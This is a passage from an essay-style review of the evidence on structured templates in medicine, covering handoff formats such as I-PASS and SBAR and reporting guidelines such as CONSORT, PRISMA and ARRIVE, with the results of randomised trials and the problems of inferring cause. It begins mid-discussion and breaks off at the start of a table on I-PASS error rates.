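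A template can also separate facts that belong together in a patient's story. Hilligoss and Moffatt-Bruce (2014), in *The limits of checklists*, distinguish two modes of thought. The paradigmatic mode sorts knowledge into categories that hold in any context, while the narrative mode arranges events in time, so that each part makes sense within the whole. They say that handoffs rely heavily on the narrative mode, whereas most interventions assume the paradigmatic one. In Mrs Haller's handoff, for example, her antibiotic, levofloxacin, is in the patient summary and her low potassium is in the action list. Both can disturb the heart's rhythm, and the combination is riskier than either alone, but the template has no slot for how one entry affects another. Someone telling the story freely might also miss the connection, but a listener who hears the two facts together is more likely to notice it.

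Some important facts fit no category in a fixed list. Mrs Haller's refusal of a breathing tube, for example, has no slot in the I-PASS handoff format. This problem extends well beyond hospitals. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star write that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They thought this was inescapable and not necessarily bad, but they called it an ethical choice.

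The usual remedy is a line marked "other". Star (2010) observes that residual categories such as "not elsewhere categorized" are common throughout modern information systems. Such a line would give Dr Weiss somewhere to record the refusal, but no reminder to do so. It would also lose the main advantage of a named slot, because an auditor who finds "other" empty can't tell whether the writer had nothing to add or forgot.

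### How to tell the objections apart

The two complaints lead to different expectations about the same ward:

| What the ward does | If support does the work | If what matters can't be listed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Hands out the form and nothing else | Staff tick boxes and little changes | Any gain is confined to the facts on the form |
| Adds training, feedback and senior backing, and staff fill in every slot | Handoffs improve | Facts on the form get across, but facts particular to the patient still go missing |
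| Gives the training and feedback without the form | Much of the improvement happens anyway | Facts particular to the patient get across if staff learn to ask questions |

Hospitals rarely try the training without the form, although that would be the most informative test. Catchpole and Russ think that checklists were necessary in aviation but not sufficient, which suggests that training alone would fall short. If training alone worked just as well, the form would be little more than an occasion for the training.

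A researcher who counts only the items on the template can find out whether support helps, because badly supported staff will leave those items blank or vague. But to find out whether staff using a template leave out important information it doesn't list, someone has to decide case by case what mattered, as the panel did in Geneva.

The remedies may also conflict. A hospital worried about careless ticking will probably enforce its form more strictly. If clinicians then spend their few minutes per patient filling in the form, they could leave out even more of the information that has no place on it. Whether this happens needs to be measured.

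### What defenders of templates answer

A common reply is that a list sets only a minimum, which people can exceed. Pronovost, who had helped to challenge the story of the simple checklist, told Penn Today that checklists improve recall and make clear "the minimum expectations". *Checklists* (2009), a review he co-wrote that year, adds that they have the potential to democratise knowledge, so that good care depends less on which doctor is on duty. This reply works well for CONSORT, which leaves authors room to report more, but less well for a handoff, where every required item takes up some of the available time.

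Anyone who relies on a fixed list assumes that auditors will treat it as a minimum. Ambe and colleagues accept that structure helps, especially for novices, but they see a problem when completing the checklist becomes the measure of a good handoff. A clinician who skips a category but gives a safer account of the patient then scores worse than one who fills in every category and leaves the receiver confused.

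Defenders of I-PASS can say that it was never just a list. In his 2021 editorial *I-PASS handover system*, Shahian stresses its extensive training materials and the synthesis by the receiver. This defence largely concedes that a list needs support, and claims that I-PASS provides it. To explain why trials by people other than its developers haven't found fewer injuries, he argues that such programmes are a process of social change, sensitive to leadership and local detail, and that randomised trials suit them badly. But if leadership and local detail can hide a benefit of I-PASS, they can also produce improvements that are credited to it.

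The receiver's part partly provides the conversation that Cohen and his co-authors want. However, they class read-back as a remedy for errors of transmission, and it did not bring out Mrs Haller's refusal. A question such as "Would she want to go to intensive care?" might have. Shahian would also let each service adapt the common framework. That helps with differences between wards, but not with differences between patients on the same ward, such as Mrs Haller and the man in the next bed.

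The biggest difficulty for the critics is that clinicians lose so much information without a template. Cohen and his co-authors themselves cite research in which ordinary handoffs dropped or corrupted important information more than 20% of the time, and in which receivers mostly asked no questions. In another study they cite, emergency and ward doctors agreed on a patient's main problem in fewer than half of handoffs. Cohen and his co-authors would reply that these handoffs were already one-way messages. But that would mean clinicians don't reliably have a conversation on their own, so something has to prompt it. A rule that the receiver must ask at least one question would do this without adding headings to the form.

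## Did CONSORT and PRISMA make research reports more complete?

Trial reports have become more complete since the first CONSORT checklist came out in 1996, and journals that endorse CONSORT tend to publish more complete reports than journals that don't. It is much harder to show that the checklist caused either difference. Several groups have tested this by randomly assigning manuscripts to different ways of enforcing a reporting guideline, and most of those ways had little effect.

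### Journals that endorse CONSORT

Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, summarised a Cochrane systematic review of 50 evaluations, which together covered 16,604 randomised trials. The main comparison used 27 measures of completeness: the 22 items of the 2001 CONSORT checklist, four sub-items on blinding, and a total score. Reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete than those in other journals on 25 of the 27 measures. Five of those differences were statistically significant at the 1% level, a stricter threshold than usual, which Turner and colleagues chose because they had doubts about many of the evaluations.

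One of the five was the total score and the other four were single items. The table shows those four and the two items on which endorsing journals did no better. The relative risk is the share of reports in endorsing journals that described the item adequately, divided by the share in other journals.

| Item | Relative risk (99% confidence interval) | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 1.81 (1.25 to 2.61) | 2,396 |
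| How the team set the sample size | 1.61 (1.13 to 2.29) | 1,843 |
| How the team generated the random sequence | 1.59 (1.38 to 1.84) | 2,231 |
| Scientific background | 1.07 (1.01 to 1.14) | 513 |
| Details of the interventions | 1.00 (0.95 to 1.05) | 638 |
| Who could take part | 0.95 (0.56 to 1.62) | 683 |

The large differences are in details of method, where advocates of templates would expect them. The small gain for scientific background was no longer significant when Turner and colleagues excluded evaluations that only loosely fit their definition of an endorsing journal.

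A relative risk doesn't show how complete the reports were. If 20% of reports in other journals described allocation concealment adequately, a relative risk of 1.81 would put endorsing journals at 36%, and nearly two-thirds of their reports would still lack an adequate description. The actual starting point was about that low in a sample of 616 trials from December 2006, ten years after the first CONSORT, cited in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016). Of the trial reports, 75% omitted how allocation was concealed, 66% omitted how the random sequence was generated, and 47% didn't define the primary endpoint, the main result that a trial sets out to measure.

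Three of the five people who wrote the Cochrane summary made up the CONSORT Group's executive, so they had an interest in a result that favoured CONSORT. They still call trial reporting "sub-optimal" in journals that endorse CONSORT, and they stress that none of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment.

### Reports over time

Studies that track reports over time mostly show improvement from a poor start. *Are Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials Improving over Time?* compared 284 reports in high-impact journals from the first months of 1995, 2000, 2005 and 2010. Over that period, more reports described allocation concealment adequately and more included a flow diagram. *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials* covers publications from 1966 to 2018, and its title describes "a positive trend but also an urgent need for improvement". It deals with both how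 well teams ran their trials and how well they described them, which are hard to separate when only the paper is available.

People who write systematic reviews depend most on these details, because they have to judge whether each trial could have been biased. *The effect of the CONSORT statement* looked at their judgements on 989 trials in Cochrane reviews. They had rated as "unclear" 39% of all the items they assessed, and 61% of the items on allocation concealment.

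Results vary between fields. In trials of inulin-type fructans, a kind of dietary fibre, *Assessment of reporting quality of randomized controlled trials* found that 15 of 36 items improved after CONSORT 2010 and the rest stayed much the same. The odds ratio for reporting the random sequence was about 15, but the samples were so small that it could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 709. Reporting was better in trials for a group of diseases that inflame the blood vessels. *Reporting Quality of Randomized Controlled Trials in Antineutrophil Cytoplasmic Autoantibody–Associated Vasculitis* found that the median report met 83% of the CONSORT 2010 items and the worst met 61%.

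*Reporting quality of randomized controlled trials* (Cho and Kim, 2025) scored 22 trials from a Korean nursing journal against the 2025 CONSORT checklist. All 22 had appeared by 2024, before the checklist was available, so the scores provide a baseline but can't show uptake. Measuring uptake would require scoring reports written after April 2025, ideally with the items new in that version scored separately from those authors had already known for years.

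### Why these comparisons can't show cause

A journal with careful editors may endorse CONSORT early and also attract careful authors. Its reports will then be more complete than those of other journals even if nobody opens the checklist. An invented example shows how large the false effect can be. Suppose that careful teams describe allocation concealment in 60% of their reports and hurried teams in 20%, wherever they publish. Suppose also that careful teams write 75% of the reports in endorsing journals but only 25% of those in other journals. Then:

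- endorsing journals: 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%
- other journals: 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%

The relative risk is 50/30, or 1.67, even though the checklist has no effect. This is about as large as the biggest differences in the Cochrane review. There is some evidence that journals differ in this way. The comparison of 284 reports also found that general medical journals did better than specialised ones on allocation concealment, flow diagrams and overall quality.

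Comparing the same journals before and after they endorsed CONSORT removes some of these differences, but research practice also changes over time for other reasons. Medical editors, for example, began to require teams to register a trial before it starts, which makes them write down their methods early. Registration was among the items that improved most in the fibre trials, and CONSORT is unlikely to explain all of that improvement. The Cochrane review also has little before-and-after evidence, with fewer than five evaluations for 15 of the 27 measures.

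The comparisons could also make CONSORT look weaker than it is. Turner and colleagues counted a journal as endorsing CONSORT if it only recommended the checklist in its instructions to authors, and they had too little information to judge whether editors checked compliance. In the vasculitis study, 15 of the 20 journals asked authors to follow CONSORT, but apart from the flow diagrams, only three papers mentioned doing so. If most authors in endorsing journals ignore the checklist, comparing journals will understate its effect for those who use it. These data can't be used to determine which of the two errors is larger.

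### The evidence on PRISMA

Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) point out in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* that most reporting guidelines have never had even this kind of evaluation. Stevens and colleagues systematically reviewed whether journals' endorsement of nine guidelines was associated with more complete reports. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* describes their results as inconclusive.

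It is unclear whether PRISMA has made systematic reviews more complete. Authors kept omitting required content after the 2009 version, and those omissions were the starting point for the 2020 revision. It is reasonable to expect PRISMA to help with some items. A team that has searched six databases has its search strategies on file, so a checklist item for them should be enough to get them into the paper. But a comparison of reviews from before and after 2009, like the studies of CONSORT, would have trouble separating the checklist's effect from other changes over the same period. Journals that publish many reviews may also have house rules that affect what gets reported.

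### Trials of help for authors

Random assignment spreads careful teams and careful journals evenly across the groups, so they don't bias the comparison. The first two of these experiments had opposite results.

Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of an online writing aid tool*, tested COBWEB (Consort-based WEB tool), which guides authors while they write. They recruited 41 master's and doctoral students and gave each the protocol of a different published trial and four hours to write six parts of the methods section. For three parts, chosen at random, the student saw the relevant CONSORT item, a list of the key elements to report, and an example of good reporting, while for the other three there was only an empty text box. Two assessors who didn't know which parts had been written with help then searched each text for details fixed in advance, such as "computer generated" and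 "blocks of 4" for the randomisation.

The average score was 7.1 out of 10 with the tool and 5.0 without it. Scores rose most for trial design, from 2.7 to 8.1, and randomisation, from 4.6 to 8.4. They did not clearly improve for blinding or outcomes, on which the students had scored above 6 without the tool. Barnes and colleagues also scored the published papers on the same trials, most of which were presumably written by experienced researchers. The sections students wrote without the tool were about as complete as those papers, and the sections they wrote with it scored 1.7 points higher than the papers.

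This is the largest effect in any of the trials, but the trial conditions favoured the tool. The assessors looked for much the same details as the prompts had asked for, and the students had four hours with nothing else to do and no co-authors to satisfy. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the aided sections may have been harder to read, but they did not measure readability.

Hopewell, Boutron and their team tried something similar with authors who were revising papers for 46 journals. All the journals endorsed CONSORT, but none required authors to submit a completed checklist. The tool, WebCONSORT, combined the main checklist and any extensions that applied to the trial into a single list. Authors in the control group got only the part of the tool that draws a flow diagram. Across 197 reports, those in the WebCONSORT group covered 51% of the items assessed, and those in the control group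 covered 47%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, −2 to 10 percentage points, excludes the 15-point gain the team had hoped to detect.

Hopewell and colleagues suggest several explanations. The combined list may have been too long, it came without instructions, and revision may be too late to introduce a checklist. They also found that authors had chosen a wrong extension, or missed one they needed, for nearly a quarter of the manuscripts. Journal staff did no better at classifying studies. Cobo and González (2016) point out in *Taking advantage of unexpected WebCONSORT results* that about a third of the manuscripts staff had selected as randomised trials weren't randomised trials, and a customised checklist is of little use if staff can't identify the type of study.

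Because the two experiments differed in many ways, either the stage of writing or the artificial setting could explain the contrast. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, tried to separate these explanations by offering help early to authors who were writing up real studies. Half of their 130 participants received a Word document that listed the items of the right guideline under the usual headings of a paper and linked to explanations and examples. The other half received only a recommendation of which guideline to use. PRISMA was one of the seven guidelines, so some participants were writing systematic reviews.

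Only 37 participants sent back a manuscript, although the team had offered all of them a free expert check of their reporting, which shows how hard it is to get busy authors to finish such an experiment. Authors with the template reported 57% of the items completely, against 50% in the control group. With so few manuscripts, the true difference could be anything from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 18. The trial doesn't show that templates fail outside the classroom, and it can't settle the question for PRISMA alone.

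When Struthers and colleagues counted partly reported items as reported, the control group's score rose from 50% to 71%, so about a fifth of the required content was present but inadequate.

### Trials of enforcement by journals

Other trials changed how journals handled submitted manuscripts. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) worked with the journal *PLOS ONE* to randomise 1,689 manuscripts. The trial tested ARRIVE (Animal Research: Reporting of In Vivo Experiments), a reporting guideline for animal studies. For half of the manuscripts, the journal told authors to complete the ARRIVE checklist, with a page number for each item, before the manuscript could proceed. Authors, academic editors and peer reviewers didn't know about the experiment.

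The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, and trained assessors scored these on 38 sub-items. In the checklist group, 301 of the 332 accepted papers had a completed checklist. None of the 672 papers met every requirement. The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant sub-items in the checklist group and 36.8% in the control group. Only the sub-item on the animals' living conditions (light cycle, temperature, food and so on) improved significantly, from 52% to 74%. The request also kept manuscripts in the editorial office about three days longer.

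Nobody at the journal compared the completed forms with the manuscripts, and Hair and colleagues think this may explain the result. An author could enter a page number on the form without changing the manuscript. The one clear gain was in information that authors already had. Every laboratory knows what its mice are fed, so an author who notices that this is missing can add it in a minute. An author who reads the item on blinding after running the experiment without it can only admit to a weakness. The results of an exploratory analysis, which wasn't part of the original plan, fit this explanation. The share of papers in which authors reported whether they had assigned animals at random rose from 29% to 42%, while reporting of blinded assessment stayed at 19%.

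Hair and colleagues also found that some items were hard to score. Their assessors agreed closely on whether the species appeared in the title, but they agreed slightly less than chance would produce on whether a paper specified the unit of analysis for at least one test. Authors can't be sure they have met a requirement if trained assessors can't agree on whether they have.

Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, tested whether peer reviewers, who already read the manuscript, could check it for missing items. In one trial, with seven journals, they emailed reviewers the ten most important and poorly reported CONSORT items, with a short description of each, and asked them to request whatever was missing. Across 243 published papers, authors adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items when reviewers got the email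 and 66.6% when they didn't. In a second trial, which used SPIRIT, the corresponding guideline for trial protocols, the figures across 178 published protocols were 46.1% with the reminder and 45.6% without it.

The confidence intervals rule out a gain of much more than 8 points in the first trial and 6 in the second, so reminding reviewers isn't enough. Speich and colleagues point out that reviewers are unpaid and busy, and that they usually come from the same field as the authors, so they may know the guideline no better. Or perhaps reviewers did ask for the missing items and authors ignored them. The team planned to read a sample of the reviews to find out.

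Blanco and colleagues gave the task to a doctoral student who knew CONSORT well and had worked on reporting guidelines for two years. At *BMJ Open*, the student checked 12 manuscripts against eight core items and wrote a report to the authors on each. The requests were specific. In one, the student asked authors to name the people who had been blinded instead of just calling the trial double-blind, and gave a model sentence. The handling editor sent each report out with the ordinary peer reviews. Another 12 manuscripts had only the ordinary reviews.

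After revision, manuscripts in the first group adequately reported an average of 7.01 of the eight items, compared with 5.68 in the control group. The difference, adjusted for how complete the manuscripts were at the start, was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). Authors revised nine manuscripts in the first group, and six of these reached the maximum score. Only one manuscript in the control group ended with the maximum score, and it had started there.

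The sample is very small, and part of the result depends on assumed scores. The journal rejected three manuscripts in each group, so these had no revised versions to score. Blanco and colleagues assigned each a final score of 8 minus its initial score, reasoning that rejecting a badly reported trial is an editorial success. This rule is odd because the worse the initial report, the higher its assumed final score. Without the six rejected manuscripts, the difference between the groups grows to 1.75 items. In the worst case, where the three in the intervention group would never have improved and the three in the control group would have become perfect, it shrinks to 0.03. Blanco and colleagues consider this case highly unlikely, and the progress of the other 18 manuscripts supports that view.

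To enter the trial, authors had to have submitted a completed CONSORT checklist, on which they listed where each item appeared in the manuscript. Even so, at the start of the trial their manuscripts adequately reported an average of only 4.6 of the eight core items.

### What separated the successes from the failures

The next table shows the trials' results on a common scale. The gains are only roughly comparable because each team scored a different set of items.

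| Trial | What the team changed | Did an expert ask authors for what was missing? | Gain in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | Prompts and examples while students wrote | No | 21 (15 to 27) |
| Blanco and colleagues | Expert report alongside peer review | Yes | 18 (4 to 32) |
| Struthers and colleagues | Template while authors wrote | No | 7 (−5 to 18) |
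| Hopewell and colleagues | Customised checklist at revision | No | 4 (−2 to 10) |
| Speich and colleagues, CONSORT | Reminder to peer reviewers | No | 3 (−3 to 8) |
| Hair and colleagues | Compulsory checklist at submission | No | 3 (difference between medians) |
| Speich and colleagues, SPIRIT | Reminder to peer reviewers | No | 0.5 (−5 to 6) |

In the two trials that clearly worked, authors learned exactly what to add to a particular passage. In one, students had the details listed above the box they were typing in. In the other, Blanco's trial at *BMJ Open*, authors got a letter about their own manuscript from someone who had read it, and they had to answer it to get published. A shorter list doesn't explain the pattern, because Blanco's doctoral student used eight items and Speich's reviewers had ten, but only the manuscripts in Blanco's trial improved. Compulsion doesn't explain it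 either, because the *PLOS ONE* checklist was compulsory in name and nine out of ten authors returned it, yet that trial did not clearly work.

Studies without random assignment had similar results. Barnes and colleagues cite an analysis of medical journals in which an active policy to enforce the CONSORT items for abstracts led to an immediate rise in completeness, which is harder to attribute to gradual improvement in research practice. Hair and colleagues cite findings that reports in ten Nature journals improved more than those in comparable journals after the publisher made a checklist compulsory at first revision. That checklist was not ARRIVE, so the difference from Hair and colleagues' own result may be due to the checklist, the stage at which it was required or the editors.

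Experts disagree about how strong the evidence for expert checking is. Speich and colleagues write that it produced a strong improvement in two randomised trials, Blanco's and a 2011 trial in which a statistician reviewed manuscripts against reporting guidelines. Blanco's team, which included a researcher who had led the 2011 trial, describes that trial's effect as slightly positive and smaller than expected. It seems safer to rely on the more modest description, which leaves Blanco's trial of 24 manuscripts as the main support for the method that works best in practice.

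It also takes a lot of time. The doctoral student needed an average of 87 minutes per manuscript to check eight items, and the current CONSORT checklist has 30. A journal could hire people for this, as *Trials* has done for protocols, or use software for some of the reading. It could also help authors earlier. The expanded checklist that Hopewell and colleagues issued with CONSORT 2025 could prompt authors much as COBWEB did, but the experience of Struthers and colleagues suggests that the hard part will be getting authors to use it while they write.

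### From a complete report to a patient

A more complete report helps patients only if someone uses the added information to make a better decision. Suppose a paper reports that the recruiters could see the allocation sequence. A reviewer might give the trial less weight, a panel might stop recommending the treatment, and some patients might avoid a treatment that doesn't work. Each step can fail, and the studies above measure only whether papers reported the information.

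There is some evidence that omissions cause problems later. Speich and colleagues note that reviewers sometimes have to leave a trial out of a meta-analysis because its report lacks information they need. Hair and colleagues cite research linking missing details about safeguards against bias in animal studies to inflated estimates of how well treatments worked. The omissions could be concealing weak methods that caused the inflation, in which case a fuller report would reveal those methods but not correct the estimates.

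Barnes and colleagues cite findings that more than 30% of trial reports don't describe the treatment in enough detail for a clinician to give the same treatment. The Cochrane review found no difference on this item between endorsing journals and others. COBWEB raised the item's score from 5.3 to 7.1 out of 10, but only in the students' exercise.

A report can also satisfy an item and still mislead the reader. Suppose a team registers a trial of a new drug with death within 90 days as its primary outcome. The drug doesn't reduce deaths, but patients who take it spend less time in intensive care. The team then reports days in intensive care as the primary outcome and defines it completely, including how and when staff measured it. Readers come away thinking the trial succeeded. CONSORT 2010 had an item for "completely defined pre-specified primary and secondary outcome measures", and an assessor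 who has only the paper would probably mark it as adequate. The outcome wasn't pre-specified, but the assessor would need the trial's registry entry to see that.

Speich and colleagues describe a trial by Jones and colleagues that gave peer reviewers the registered primary outcome. This did not make published outcomes match the registered ones more often. Showing reviewers the discrepancy apparently wasn't enough to get it corrected, a result similar to that of the email reminders.

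The enforcement trials provide little evidence on the reporting of side effects, the part of a report that matters most directly to patients. None of Blanco's eight items concerns side effects. Hopewell and her team left the CONSORT extension on harms out of WebCONSORT because it applies to every trial, and their tool was for selecting extensions that apply only to some. Struthers and colleagues had meant to include it in their templates, but ran into copyright and licence restrictions. The 2001 checklist's item on adverse events wasn't among those that improved significantly in the Cochrane review. In the ARRIVE trial, about 1% of papers met the sub-item on adverse events without the checklist and 2% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. These were animal studies, but the figures suggest that a checklist alone is unlikely to get side effects reported.

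Barnes, Blanco, Hair, Hopewell and Struthers all scored texts and did not measure patients' health, as did the evaluators in the Cochrane review, so none of their studies links CONSORT, PRISMA or ARRIVE to better outcomes for patients. The two trials by Speich and colleagues also measured no health outcome in individuals, which made them hard to register because registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov refuse such studies. The refusal was later reversed.

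## Did SBAR and I-PASS reduce harm to patients?

Hospitals that introduced I-PASS with its developers' help recorded fewer injuries afterwards, and their clinicians gave fuller handoffs. But the two randomised trials of I-PASS found no significant clinical benefit, and the evidence for SBAR is weaker. To show that a handoff format protects patients, researchers have to show that clinicians include its elements more often, that fewer patients come to harm, and that the fuller handoffs are the reason. For I-PASS, the evidence is fairly good that the elements appear more often and mixed that harm falls. Hardly any study tests whether fuller handoffs reduce harm.

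Hospitals adopted these formats after little testing. *Systematic review of handoff mnemonics literature* (Riesenberg, Leitzsch and Little, 2009) found 46 articles describing 24 handoff mnemonics, and 38 of the articles had appeared in the previous three years. SBAR was the most popular. Only four studies examined whether a mnemonic worked, and the largest had a sample of 100.

### Do clinicians include more of the named elements?

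McCarthy, Motala and colleagues (2025), in *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions*, the journal version of AHRQ's review, summarise earlier work by Lo, Rotteau and Shojania on how faithfully people use SBAR. Lo and colleagues gathered 28 studies, most of them involving nurses. The researchers who checked adherence mainly scored audio or video recordings for SBAR's elements. All the large improvements came from classrooms, while those on wards were small to moderate.

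Another review, *The teaching of tools for structured team communication* (2016), found some evidence that students communicate more clearly and fully after learning such a tool, but little evidence that they use the skill in clinical work. Results for the CONSORT writing tools followed a similar pattern.

The evidence is better for I-PASS. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, introduced it to residents at nine hospitals with paediatric training programmes. The mnemonic was only one part of what the hospitals received. AHRQ lists the rest of the bundle:

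- a two-hour workshop, part of it on TeamSTEPPS, a general course in teamwork
- an hour of role play and simulation
- a computer module for private study
- a development programme for senior doctors
- forms on which senior doctors recorded what they saw at real handoffs, so that they could give residents feedback
- a campaign to change attitudes to handoffs in the hospital

The researchers then scored printed handoff documents for nine elements and recordings of spoken handoffs for five. Residents included each of the 14 elements significantly more often after the programme. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before (2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4), so residents may have become more concise, or they may have dropped other things.

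A later study by the same group covered 32 hospitals, including community and adult hospitals. The I-PASS team coached them from outside but gave them much less money and administrative help than the first nine hospitals had received. According to Harvard Medical School, the share of spoken handoffs that were complete rose from 20% to 66%, and the share of written ones from 10% to 74%. The team also scored quality, which comes closer to measuring adequacy than counting filled slots does. The share of spoken handoffs with a high-quality patient summary rose from 39% to 81%, and receivers gave a high-quality synthesis 83% of the time, up from 31%.

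Supervising doctors at each hospital collected the data on spoken handoffs. They presumably knew whether I-PASS had started on their ward, so they may have scored the later handoffs more leniently. Leniency alone is unlikely to explain the rise in complete handoffs from 20% to 66%. Still, a third of spoken handoffs remained incomplete even with coaching.

Clinicians who get the I-PASS form without the rest of the bundle may not use it for long. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot among hospitalists (doctors who look after inpatients only) at a large hospital in Atlanta. The group couldn't provide the whole bundle, so it added an I-PASS form to the electronic record and replaced the spoken handoff with a chat message. In a survey, 79% of respondents were satisfied with shift handoffs, but clinicians had used the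 form only 45% of the time. They stopped using it when the project ended, although it was still in the record system.

To find out why, Kapuria and colleagues spoke to 13 of the group's 37 clinicians. Several resented filling in a form for every patient, including stable ones, when the same facts were already in the record. They also suspected that the night staff didn't read it. One mentioned that night clinicians cover about 100 patients and mainly need to know which ones the day team is worried about. I-PASS grades such patients as "watchers", but their entries were hard to find among everyone else's on the form. Another clinician "half-heartedly tried for a couple months" and gave up.

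Some of the 13 nevertheless thought the project had helped by making people think about handoffs. Colleagues who never used the form had started to send chat messages about their patients. If the group had measured only satisfaction, it could easily have credited the form with an improvement that came from the extra attention to handoffs. In the 32-hospital study, by contrast, the hospitals were still using I-PASS a year after the study ended. The training and coaching may explain the difference, though hospitals that join a large study are probably more motivated than most.

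### SBAR and harm

Müller, Jürgens and colleagues looked for studies in which a hospital or nursing home brought SBAR into routine care and counted at least one kind of harm (*Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety*, 2018). They left out larger improvement programmes because no one could tell how much of the effect came from SBAR. Eleven studies qualified, eight of which used a before-and-after design. Müller and colleagues rated one study strong, one moderate and nine weak.

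The eleven studies measured 26 patient outcomes, of which eight improved significantly. Another 11 improved numerically, but the researchers reported no statistical test for them. Six didn't change significantly and one got worse. The table gives results from seven of the studies.

| Where and how staff used SBAR | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes, phone calls about the blood thinner warfarin | Randomised | Blood tests in the target range 4.5% more of the time; odds ratio for warfarin injuries 0.9 (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 1.4) |
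| Anaesthetic departments, handoffs | Controlled, not randomised | Share of incident reports due to communication errors fell from 31% to 11% |
| Surgical wards, handoffs | Controlled, not randomised | One serious event in the whole study, so no difference to find |
| Hospital, phone calls about patients who were getting worse | Before-and-after | Unexpected deaths fell from 0.99 to 0.34 per 1,000 admissions |
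| Hospital, handoffs | Before-and-after | Deaths down 11%, MRSA bloodstream infections down 83%; no statistical tests |
| Nursing home, phone calls, 6 months | Before-and-after | Significantly fewer avoidable hospital admissions |
| Nursing homes, phone calls, 20 months | Before-and-after | No significant change in preventable transfers to hospital |

The fall in unexpected deaths is the most striking of these results. Admissions to intensive care at the same hospital rose from 13.1 to 14.8 per 1,000, which Müller and colleagues count as an improvement, presumably because patients reached intensive care before they collapsed. This is plausible, since a nurse who has to end the call with a recommendation will more often ask the doctor to come now. But one urgent problem, reported to a doctor who can act on it, is easier to fit into four headings than a shift handoff of twenty patients. Müller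 and colleagues conclude that the evidence for SBAR is strongest for phone calls.

The 83% fall in MRSA infections is a reason to doubt that the handoff format caused the hospital's improvements. MRSA is a bacterium that resists common antibiotics, and hospitals fight it with hand washing, screening and isolation. A better handoff might help a little, because the next nurse would know who is infected, but it can't plausibly prevent four in five infections. The hospital must have been taking other measures against MRSA at the time, and some of those may also explain its 11% fall in deaths.

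Counts of harm can also change because staff report differently. In a rehabilitation unit that introduced SBAR, falls went up while serious falls went down. Müller and colleagues suggest that staff may have become more alert to falls and reported more of the minor ones. The drop in communication-related incident reports in the anaesthetic departments could also reflect a change in reporting, since staff decide what to report.

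Small numbers can also make a chance difference look like an improvement. *The design and application of an intensive care unit point-of-care nursing handover* reports problems such as skin damage in 3 of 60 handovers before intensive care nurses used an SBAR checklist and in 1 of 60 after. This is a fall of two-thirds, but four problems would split at least that unevenly about six times in ten even if the checklist had no effect.

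Lazzari and Rabottini (2025), in *The use of Introduction, Situation, Background, Assessment, and Recommendation handover*, pooled 29 studies of SBAR and its variant ISBAR and concluded that the format reduces medical errors. They concede that almost all the studies were cross-sectional, meaning that they looked at one point in time, and so can't show causation. *Intrahospital Handovers before and after the Implementation of ISBAR Communication* cites a Norwegian survey in which 95% of nurses said ISBAR had improved patients' treatment and safety, but calls for clinical trials.

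Selective publication probably makes handoff formats look more effective than they are. Keebler, Lazzara and colleagues (2016), in *Meta analyses of the effects of standardized handoff protocols*, pooled 36 before-and-after studies of all kinds of handoff formats. A trade article about their work, *Patient handoff protocols* (2016), reports that they found signs that studies showing no effect were going unpublished.

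### A trial with a dummy checklist

A 2021 German pilot trial by Verholen, Vogt and colleagues, which AHRQ describes, avoided several of these problems. It tested ISBAR3, a version of SBAR with added steps for identification, read-back and risk. Sixty-one doctors on seven intensive care wards used it on a tablet at both daily shift changes. During control periods, the tablet showed a different checklist covering items such as vaccination, insurance and a contact person.

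The dummy checklist serves as a placebo. Doctors may give better handoffs when they know researchers are watching, whatever is on the screen, but that effect should cancel out because both groups had a tablet. The doctors received only brief instructions, so the trial is also a fair test of a form's effect when a hospital introduces it with hardly any training.

Over 1,038 admissions, there was no significant difference in deaths, length of stay or readmission to intensive care. Organ function in the first 24 hours did differ, but the two versions of the review disagree on the direction. ISBAR3 patients did better according to AHRQ's report, but worse according to McCarthy and colleagues, who found no difference later on. Until someone corrects one version, the finding can't count as evidence for or against ISBAR3.

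The trial could only have detected a very large benefit. If a tenth of intensive care patients die and half of the admissions fell in each kind of period, the death rates would have to differ by about 3.7 percentage points to be statistically significant. Even if ISBAR3 prevented 17% of all deaths, the top of the range that the earlier formula gave for injuries, the rate would fall only from 10% to 8.3%. Most people who die in intensive care die of their illness, which no handoff can prevent. The trial is therefore good evidence that ISBAR3 has no dramatic effect on deaths, but it provides very little evidence about whether it has a modest one.

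### I-PASS and harm, from two wards to 32 hospitals

I-PASS began with a smaller study on two general paediatric wards, published by Starmer and colleagues in 2013. The programme in that study used an earlier mnemonic, SIGNOUT?, moved the handoff to a quiet, private room, and merged the separate intern and senior resident handoffs into one.

The team defined a medical error as any failure in the process of care, whether or not it hurt anyone. An adverse event was an unintended consequence of care that harmed the patient, whether or not it was preventable. According to AHRQ, the researchers asked clinicians for error reports every day and also collected formal incident reports. Doctors on the research team then reviewed each suspected incident without knowing whether it happened before or after the change. This blinding matters because deciding whether harm was preventable takes judgement,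 and reviewers who hope that a programme works could easily classify the later cases more leniently.

Across 1,255 admissions, errors fell from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions, and preventable adverse events fell from 3.3 to 1.5. The drop in preventable adverse events is based on few events, roughly 21 before and 9 after.

The nine-hospital study was much larger. Starmer and colleagues again looked for errors through active surveillance instead of waiting for staff to file reports. They covered 10,740 admissions, about half before the programme and half after it:

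| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
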